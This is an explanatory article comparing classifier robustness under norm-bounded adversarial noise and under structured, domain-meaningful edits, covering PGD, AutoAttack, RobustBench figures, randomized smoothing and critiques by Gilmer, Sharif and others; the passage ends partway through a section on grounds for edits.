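# Robustness of classifiers to structured, interpretable perturbations compared with adversarial and norm-bounded noise

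## What it means to perturb an input and to be robust

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It may label photographs by the animal in them, or approve or reject loan applications. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A network can be very accurate on new examples and still get an input wrong after a change that a person would hardly notice or would think irrelevant. A classifier is robust to a kind of change if its answers stay right when inputs change in that way.

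A classifier is therefore robust only to particular kinds of change, and researchers disagree about which kinds to test. Much of the field uses norm-bounded noise, which is limited only by a numerical measure of its size. Other researchers make changes that mean something in the domain, such as a small rotation, a reworded sentence or a corrected income figure. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (Kuriabov, Miller and Li, 2026) calls these "structured, interpretable perturbations" and contrasts them with norm-bounded noise. A structured edit, for short, is a change that can be described in the domain's terms and that a practitioner could justify. The choice between the two raises the question of what each test shows that the other misses, though a third group of researchers thinks this choice matters less than how often a classifier fails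 on the inputs it will really meet.

### Perturbation sets, norms and budgets

A classifier takes an input $x$, whose correct class is $y$, and predicts a class $f(x)$. The input is a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels as $h \times w$ brightness values, each between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for every class, and $f(x)$ is the class with the highest score.

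The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains all the changed versions of $x$ that a test allows. Nothing in this idea requires a notion of distance. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) defines the set simply as the allowed replacements for $x$, whatever they are. In practice most work on images does use distance, and it measures distance with a norm, a formula that turns a whole list of changes into one number. Three norms are common:

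- L0 counts the pixels that changed, however much each one changed.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: square every pixel's change, add the squares, take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. It puts no limit on how many pixels change.

The budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest norm that a perturbation may have. A norm and a budget together give a norm ball,

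$$S(x) = \{\,x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\},$$

where $p$ is 0, 2 or infinity. Any change inside the ball is allowed, whatever it looks like.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of image classifiers with fixed budgets. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, the budget is 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. (Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps.) For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. These budgets are meant to be small enough that the correct class stays the same everywhere in the ball. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) still calls a budget of 8/255 the standard adversarial threat model (the security term for what an attacker may do).

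Nobody seems to believe that these norms capture human vision. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concedes the same about L2 and L-infinity, but defends them because they make the threat model mathematically explicit.

### An edge that moves by one pixel

The size of an image change as measured by a norm can differ greatly from how large it looks to a viewer. For example, a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels might be black (0) to the left of a vertical edge and white (1) to the right. Moving the edge one pixel to the left changes one column of 32 pixels from 0 to 1 and leaves the other 992 pixels unchanged.

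Shifting the edge changes 32 pixels by 1 each, so the L-infinity distance is 1 and the L2 distance is $\sqrt{32 \times 1^2} \approx 5.66$. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by at most 0.031. Even if all 1,024 pixels change by that much, the L2 distance is only $0.031 \times \sqrt{1024} \approx 1.0$. The shifted image looks the same to a viewer, but its L-infinity distance is about 32 times the budget, and its L2 distance is more than five times the largest that the budget allows.

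Under L0, the order reverses and the shift is the smaller perturbation, because it changes 32 pixels while faint noise over the whole image changes 1,024. Whether a change counts as "small" depends on the norm, which the tester has to choose.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) argue in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images close in a norm look alike, but that images can also look alike when they are far apart in that norm. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, doubts that closeness in a norm guarantees similar appearance, since erasing a few important edges can alter what people see through a change that is small in norm. Borji would drop distance from the definition and count a changed input against the classifier whenever the correct class stays the same and the classifier gets it wrong. This covers rotation,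 scaling and blur as well as faint noise, but it requires someone to establish that the correct class has not changed.

### Structured edits in the same notation

Structured edits also define a perturbation set. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, describe an edit as a function $g$ that takes the input and a few settings $t$ and returns the edited input:

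$$S(x) = \{\,g(x, t) : t \in T\,\},$$

where $T$ is the range of permitted settings. Rotation needs one setting, the angle. A shift needs two, one across and one down. Covering part of the image with a square patch needs three, for the position of the patch and its size. A tester can still speak of a budget, but the budget now limits the settings: at most 10 degrees, say, or at most one pixel. Measured like this, the moved edge is about as small as a shift can be.

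The formula also covers ordinary pixel noise, so the norm ball is a special case in which every pixel has its own setting, the amount by which it changes. Noise and edits differ in how many settings they have and whether each one is meaningful by itself. A rotation has one setting, which a photographer could explain, while noise on the grey image above has 1,024, none of which means anything alone.

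Outside images the edits look different:

- **An image.** Rotate a photograph of a road sign by five degrees, as if the camera had tilted.
- **A table row.** Correct the income on a loan application from 42,000 to 41,800. Kuriabov and colleagues use credit approval as an example, where a modest rise in reported income or credit score may turn a rejection into an approval. They also mention clinical data, where a prediction may change under an edit smaller than the instrument's measurement resolution.
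- **A sentence.** Replace "the film drags from start to finish" with "from start to finish, the film drags".

### Does any change fail, or how often do changes fail?

Once the perturbation set is fixed, there are still two quite different things to ask about it. One can ask whether a failure exists:

$$\text{is there any } x' \in S(x) \text{ with } f(x') \ne y\,?$$

Or one can choose a probability distribution $\omega$ over the set and ask for the failure rate:

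$$\Pr_{x' \sim \omega}\left[f(x') \ne y\right].$$

Testers address the first question with adversarial search, looking for an allowed change that makes the classifier fail, and the second with random draws. For the first question, the score over a test set is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation tried. Checking every point of a norm ball is generally intractable, so a search can miss failures, which makes the score too high.

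The two questions can have opposite answers for the same image and the same ball. Consider a toy classifier that multiplies each of 1,024 pixels by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose that a cat image has a total of 10, and that every pixel can move up or down by 0.031. An attacker who knows the weights moves each pixel in whichever direction lowers the total. Each move lowers it by 0.031, so all 1,024 lower it by about 32, which is more than enough to change the answer. If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel instead, the moves mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by about $0.031 \times \sqrt{1024} \approx 1$. The probability that it falls by 10 or more is below one in $10^{21}$.

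Attacks on real networks exploit the same arithmetic. The fast gradient sign method, which Carlini and Wagner describe, uses the network's gradient to determine whether brightening or darkening each pixel would help the attacker, then changes every pixel at once by the full budget.

The gap of 32 in the toy example is the square root of 1,024, the number of input dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that for a linear classifier on inputs with $d$ dimensions, noise in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the prediction. The result extends to networks if the boundary between the classes is nearly flat around the input. They also showed that if an attacker can search only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the factor is about $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ is 1% of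 $d$, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum. This result can't be assumed to hold for structured edits such as rotation, because the few directions in which a rotation moves an image are not chosen at random.

Experiments agree with the theory. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compared attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with as many as 700,000 random perturbations per image, and counted an image as a failure if even one draw fooled the network. Except at large budgets, the random draws found far fewer failures than the attacks did. The paper also tested random noise biased towards the direction an attack had found. At 8/255 on ImageNet, an attack designed to find broad regions of failure succeeded on 99.5% of images. Noise moderately biased towards the same directions caused errors only 17.8% of the time, so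 many of these failures occupy a fairly narrow part of the ball.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the average probability of a correct answer with the adversarial score, which is the share of inputs with no failing change. For a given perturbation set, the average can never be lower than the adversarial score, because an input with no failing change is classified correctly with probability 1. The average depends on the distribution of changes as well as on the classifier, and the tester rarely knows that distribution. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the worst distribution within a permitted family, which gives a score between the other two. If the family includes every distribution, even one that puts all its weight on a single change, this score falls to the adversarial one.

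Definitions also differ on what counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues compare the prediction on the perturbed input with the correct class. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, compares it with the prediction on the original input, so a classifier that keeps making the same wrong prediction counts as stable. The two comparisons give the same result when the classifier is right about the original input and the perturbation does not change the correct class.

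### "Adversarial" does not mean "norm-bounded"

"Norm-bounded" describes which changes are allowed, and "adversarial" describes how someone chooses among them, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that an example is adversarial because an attacker designed it to cause a mistake. The change need not be small, and the attacker need not even start from an existing input. The attackers they consider range from those limited to changes no human could detect to those free to use any input. In one of their cases, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match crops the picture or films a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter. These changes are large and obvious, but viewers tolerate them as long as they can follow the fight.

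An adversary can therefore search over structured edits. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. A standard CIFAR-10 network classified 61% of images correctly when they drew the settings at random, but 3% when they tried every combination on a grid. The same applies to text, where *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats a valid paraphrase that flips the prediction as sufficient evidence of vulnerability.

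Methods that estimate how often a classifier fails do not necessarily use realistic changes. Of the 15 entries in Zhao's table of such methods, 12 use random noise in a norm ball, two use edits such as rotation, and one alters characters in text. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) does measure average performance under recognisable changes. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including fog and motion blur, at five levels of severity. A companion benchmark slides a photograph sideways one pixel at a time and counts how often the prediction changes from one frame to the next.

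| | Does any allowed change fail? | How often do allowed changes fail? |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm ball** | Attacks within 8/255 (Croce and colleagues) | Random noise of a fixed size (Rossolini) |
| **Structured edits** | Grid search over rotations and shifts (Engstrom and colleagues) | Random rotations and shifts (Engstrom and colleagues); sliding photographs (Hendrycks and Dietterich) |

The usual terms blur the grid's two distinctions, the kind of change and how it is searched for. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists adversarial, corruption and semantic robustness as separate concepts, but also notes that some researchers speak of "semantic adversarial attacks", which belong under two of those headings. When Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast corruption robustness with adversarial robustness, they compare average performance on recognisable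 changes with worst-case performance in a norm ball, so both the kind of change and the search differ. If a classifier does well on one and badly on the other, the two scores alone are not enough to tell which difference is responsible.

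## The case for testing inside a norm ball

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for testing a classifier on the worst allowed change. First, someone may attack the system. Second, rare failures matter even without an attacker, and random testing tends to miss them. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding any failure. Third, worst-case testing allows a comparison with people. A classifier that beats humans on ordinary images can do no better than guessing under changes that would hardly trouble a human.

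A search for the worst change to an image needs a limit, because an attacker without one can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated limit, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. A norm ball is one such limit, and a computer can check it by subtracting one image from the other and measuring the difference. The tester decides once, when choosing the budget (the largest change allowed), that changes of that size will leave the cat recognizable, so nobody has to inspect each changed image. Laboratories that use the same norm and budget test the same set of changes, so they can compare their results.

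A change of eight brightness steps out of 255 does not turn a cat into a truck, so a classifier that changes its answer within such a small ball has made a mistake, even if it copes well with fog or rotation. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, take such mistakes as evidence that networks work differently from people even where they match human performance. They distinguish attacks that exploit brittle patterns, which predict the class but which people don't use, from attacks that exploit a flaw in one particular trained network. When they built attacks that did not carry over to retrained copies of the network, routine changes such as flips and crops restored the right answer about 86% of the time. Ordinary attacks still worked after the same changes about 95% of the time. Both causes produce errors, but a network that relies on brittle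 patterns is using real information in its training data, so "malfunction" is a less obvious word for what it does.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search inside a norm ball is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct class, and it looks for the allowed image with the highest loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual tool. For an L-infinity ball it works like this:

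1. Start from the original image or from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball, which means clipping any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. Clip to the valid range of 0 to 1 as well.
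5. Repeat from step 2, and perhaps run the whole search again from other starting points.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, the budget is 0.031 and the step is 0.010. If the gradient keeps pushing the pixel upwards, it goes to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530, then stops at 0.531. The fast gradient sign method jumps straight to 0.531. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can reverse the pixel's direction if the network's response changes.

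Because the loss is a bumpy function of the image, PGD could get stuck on minor bumps. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better and called PGD a universal "first-order adversary". Their experiments could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient-based attacks would not find.

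### Adversarial training

The same search can serve as a training method. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss in each example's perturbation set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

The defender chooses weights to minimize the maximum loss an attacker can cause within the norm ball. The trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current network, and updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Each new batch requires another search because the weights have changed. Ten PGD steps per image make training take roughly eleven times as much computation, which helps explain why large models are often trained with fewer steps. The four main ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not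 entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD.

If the worst loss were close to zero on every example, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on them. The formula attracted Mądry and colleagues because it describes protection against a whole set of changes, whereas earlier defences had targeted particular attacks. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness but doesn't guarantee it. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to be robust than to classify unperturbed images correctly.

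### AutoAttack and the current figures

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated robustness scores to two weaknesses in how people used PGD.

One weakness of standard projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size, which the tester has to guess. Auto-PGD instead starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

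The other weakness is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. If one multiplies all of a network's class scores by 1,000, every prediction stays the same. But the probability of the top class now rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and merely dividing its scores by a constant let PGD find many more failures. They proposed a loss that such rescaling cannot affect:

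$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. A common factor cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction.

AutoAttack combines four searches and needs no tuning. It runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, then Auto-PGD with the new loss, then FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and finally Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Each search runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed, and the classifier fails on an image if any search succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They recommended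 AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not call it the ultimate attack.

AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, the public leaderboard. Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have zero gradients, add randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, because these defences tend to block attacks without removing the failures. They also invite attacks tailored to a particular entry, and the leaderboard ranks models by the lowest score anyone has obtained. MeanSparse, a modification to an already trained network, reached 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a tailored attack cut its score to 73.10%, and RobustBench lists it second.

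The leading entries in 2026 are as follows, with ordinary networks for comparison. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Images and budget | Leading entry, clean | Leading entry, robust | Ordinary network, clean | Ordinary network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0% |

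Ordinarily trained networks score zero in the table because an attacker can fool them on essentially every image. Adversarial training has improved a great deal since the model of Mądry and colleagues, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 now stands at 44.04%. Yet for about 20% of the test images, the leading CIFAR-10 model is still right on the original and wrong on a perturbed version, despite training on 300 million additional synthetic images.

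The best results seem to be improving more slowly. The leading CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. The ImageNet figure is the best in the collection of downloadable models from Croce and colleagues, which omits some published work, such as the large-scale training in Wang (2024), *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

The table may also understate how much clean accuracy is lost in making a model robust. The leading ImageNet model has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network beside it, but it uses a different, larger architecture. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinarily trained reference models and finds that recent robust models have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy, but that it remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

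### Why random noise is no substitute

Testing with random noise would take much less computation, but Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the predicted label, where $d$ is the input dimension.

Let the classifier compute a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and answer "cat" when $s$ is positive. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by

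$$w \cdot \delta = \|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the weights $w$. An attacker points $\delta$ directly against $w$, so that $\cos\varphi = -1$, and reaches the boundary with a perturbation of length $r^* = s/\|w\|_2$. Along any other line through the image, the distance to the boundary is $r^*/|\cos\varphi|$.

For a random direction, $|\cos\varphi|$ is typically small. In $d$ dimensions one can choose $d$ perpendicular axes, with $w$ along one of them. The squared cosines between any direction and these axes add up to 1. For a random direction they all have the same average, which must be $1/d$. A typical $|\cos\varphi|$ is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which makes the distance about $\sqrt{d}\,r^*$. CIFAR-10 images have $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, so for them the distance is about $\sqrt{3072}\,r^* \approx 55\,r^*$.

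If a CIFAR-10 image is at an L2 distance of 0.1 from the decision boundary, an attacker can reach the boundary by changing a typical value by less than half a brightness step out of 255. Random noise needs an L2 length of about 5.5 to reach it, or roughly 25 steps per value, which is visible as grain. A tester who adds milder noise will usually see no failure and learn little about how close the boundary is. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, obtained the same $\sqrt{d}$ scaling for linear classifiers under both kinds of noise, provided that the weights point in a random direction.

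The derivation also explains the factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$ for an attacker who can search a random $m$-dimensional subspace. The projection of $w$ onto that subspace has, on average, $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and the attacker can align the perturbation with this projection.

For neural networks, Fawzi and colleagues need the boundary to be nearly flat, which they measure by its curvature. At each point on the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. If the curvature is small enough compared with $m/d$, the factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$ still holds up to constants. The condition is demanding for a single random direction, since on CIFAR-10 the radius would have to be more than 15,000 times the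 distance from the image to the boundary.

The proof therefore covers only very flat boundaries, but experiments closely matched its prediction. Fawzi and colleagues measured the smallest successful perturbation in random subspaces for four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each. On average the measurements were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted values, even when the subspace had only 1% of the dimensions. They did not measure the curvature itself, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met. They also restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random, and found that a message too faint to see was enough to change the network's classification.

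### A certificate made from noise

Testing a classifier with random noise cannot replace attacking it, but randomized smoothing uses random noise to turn the classifier into a new one with a robustness guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

Take any classifier $f$, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the input, and record the prediction. Do this many times. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ predicts most often. If that class has a probability $p$ above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

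$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function: $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, it is about 1.28, and the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. An attacker could change 1,000 values by 0.02 each, about five brightness steps, and the answer would provably stay the same.

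The proof asks how badly $f$ could behave, given only that it returns the top class on 90% of the noisy copies. An attacker's perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with 90% of the original cloud on the near side. That boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. Moving the cloud by $\|\delta\|_2$ reduces the top class's share to

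$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < 0.64$. Every other $f$ with the same 90% does at least as well.

The argument does not depend on how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, methods that check a network exactly could not handle more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius is the largest that can be certified from the class probabilities alone, and that the region certifiable from these with Gaussian noise is exactly an L2 ball. That result is a better reason than convention to use an L2 ball for this kind of certificate.

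Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates a cautious lower bound from samples, and the certificate holds with a chosen high probability instead of with certainty. More noise permits larger radii but also makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%.

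A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. On their leaderboard, Croce and colleagues report only the upper bound, because certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, particularly for networks not trained for certification.

### What defenders of the norm ball concede

The researchers who built these tests present the norm ball as only a partial model of what can go wrong. Mądry and colleagues call robustness to well-defined attacks a stepping stone towards fully resistant models, and they consider better measures of perceptual similarity an important research direction. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as "necessary but not sufficient". Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" and accept that it does not match real-world threats well. Critics from computer security make this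 last point much more forcefully.

Recent work has identified further limits of testing inside a norm ball. In *How Much Do ℓ_1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) say that norm budgets make comparisons reproducible, but show that a budget leaves much about an attack unspecified. They studied the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. When they also capped the change to any single value at 32/255 or less, attacks on ordinary networks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest single change typically shrank by 80%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* examined its four main models and 17 others from RobustBench, and concluded that a classifier can be robust inside the ball without sorting images as people do.

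Carlini and colleagues argue that a classifier that is not robust inside the norm ball is almost certainly not robust to more realistic attacks either, though they grant that robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness to those attacks. Their argument holds strictly when the set of realistic perturbations contains the ball, as it does for an attacker who can edit an image file freely, but not when the attacker can only tilt the camera and cannot adjust 3,072 values one by one. In that case, the claim is a prediction about how networks behave, and only tests with the realistic changes can confirm it.

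## The case for testing with edits a practitioner could justify

Few real attackers have a reason to keep their changes inside a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 against well over fifty papers on defences. Nearly all of these papers assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may add any perturbation whose norm stays within a budget. Security was the stated motive for many of them, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service that someone would want to attack under those rules.

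### What real attackers have to preserve

They classified attackers by the inputs that each can submit:

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
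| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for real | A television advertisement that hides a command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that delivers its advertisement, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief's attempt to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition |

Under the last three constraints, the attacker can build an input from scratch, so there is no original to measure distance from. Only the first constraint resembles a small norm ball, and Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case for it. A subtle attack often helps the attacker because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input.

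Papers on adversarial examples often describe an attacker who alters a stop sign so slightly that only a self-driving car misreads it. This takes skill and may not work on the car's actual classifier, whereas knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since the wind blows them down. Similarly, a driver who wants to evade traffic cameras gains little from a plate that fools only the software, because a person may review the photograph, while a spray that overexposes the photograph defeats both the software and the reviewer.

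Gilmer and colleagues also tried a content-preserving attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity budget. They let the attacker change background pixels freely but not the digit or its immediate surroundings, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a randomly oriented line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the network. A larger L-infinity budget would not have helped, because one large enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include images of other digits.

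The easiest attack of all is to submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier, which Gilmer and colleagues counted against many of the defences they reviewed. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, put the matter differently. In his view the trade depends on how often attackers will really be present, and on whether they can find and repeat an error easily. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers who stay inside the ball, the robust network makes fewer errors overall once

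$$q > \frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_c + \Delta_r},$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the clean accuracy it gives up and $\Delta_r$ the robust accuracy it gains. For one defended network in the 2018 paper the threshold was 7.1%. The leading CIFAR-10 model gives up 1.10 points against the ordinary network on the leaderboard and gains 73.71, which puts the threshold at about 1.5%, though the two networks differ in more than their training. So the complaint about clean accuracy has lost some of its force since 2018. The complaint about realism has not, because the calculation still assumes attackers who respect the ball.

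### Harmless changes outside the ball, harmful ones inside

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in an Lp-norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. A norm ball around an image can therefore exclude images that look like it and include images that don't.

The norm ball leaves out some harmless changes, such as moving an edge by one pixel. Sharif and colleagues measured slightly rotated and shifted photographs of a dog and a horse, and these also fell far outside the usual ball. A good score inside the ball is therefore not evidence that a classifier handles such images well.

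A small norm also does not guarantee that a change preserves the right answer. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images, some of which the researchers had altered to mislead both people and networks. For MNIST, a team member redrew digits by hand, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average, about as many as published L0 attacks changed. People gave the original label for 3% of the redrawn digits, compared with 95% of the untouched ones. On CIFAR-10, people's accuracy fell from 91% to 36% at an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and from 93% to 57% at an L2 distance of 6.

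The CIFAR-10 distances are about three and twelve times the budgets now in standard use, so they are not evidence that the norm balls used today contain images whose correct label has changed. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller budgets might be safe. The MNIST result is harder to dismiss, at least for L0. Where the ball does contain such images, a classifier that correctly changes its answer is scored as wrong. Adversarial training can then make the classifier ignore changes that matter, a fault known as excessive invariance.

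A small ball around a patient's record may contain impossible records, such as one in which the lower blood pressure reading exceeds the upper one. Kuriabov and colleagues call edits that ignore how features are related "numerically small but conceptually nonsensical". A classifier can fail on an impossible record, but no patient will ever trigger that failure.

Sharif and colleagues found both errors again with SSIM, a measure of image quality that tracks human judgement better than a norm does. SSIM was only 0.36 out of 1 for the slightly rotated horse, but 0.95 for two portraits with different people's faces.

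### Four grounds for an edit

Kuriabov and colleagues want perturbations to be "aligned with domain structure", not chosen only for a small norm or for invisibility. Attackers don't need their changes to make sense, but Kuriabov and colleagues are concerned with explanation, where a change that flips a prediction should make sense to the applicant or doctor who sees it. The altered MNIST backgrounds were realistic in the sense of Gilmer and colleagues, but their pixel values had no meaning to anyone. A practitioner who wants edits that are both realistic and intelligible can justify them on at least four grounds.

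Measurement error can justify small edits to a classifier's inputs. Suppose a blood test reads 100 and repeated measurements have a standard deviation of 5. Most repeats will fall between 90 and 110. If a classifier gives one diagnosis at 98 and another at 102, measurement error alone can change the patient's diagnosis. Fuss, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of stability in a machine-learning score for primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder that raises blood pressure. They used repeated measurements of pooled plasma and three samples taken from each patient on different days. Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is Varied*, complained that machine learning had so far neglected such variation. Edits based on measurement error can form something very like a norm ball, with a separate limit for each feature, but the limits come from the laboratory's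 own records.

Some perturbations, such as sensor drift and missing data, occur without anyone's intent. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) tested an anomaly detector on time series from a space application, and domain experts helped set the range of each perturbation. The researchers compared perturbations at similar signal-to-noise ratios, which for a given series means similar L2 norms, and found that the kind of perturbation still mattered. Strong Poisson noise made the detector miss up to 100% of anomalies, while a linear trend or missing data had a fairly stable effect.

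An edit is feasible if someone could make it and would have a reason to. Spammers, for example, misspell the words that filters look for while keeping the advertisement readable. Gilmer and colleagues present an earlier study of this trick as a model for the field because it began with what spammers were doing and developed a filter to withstand it.

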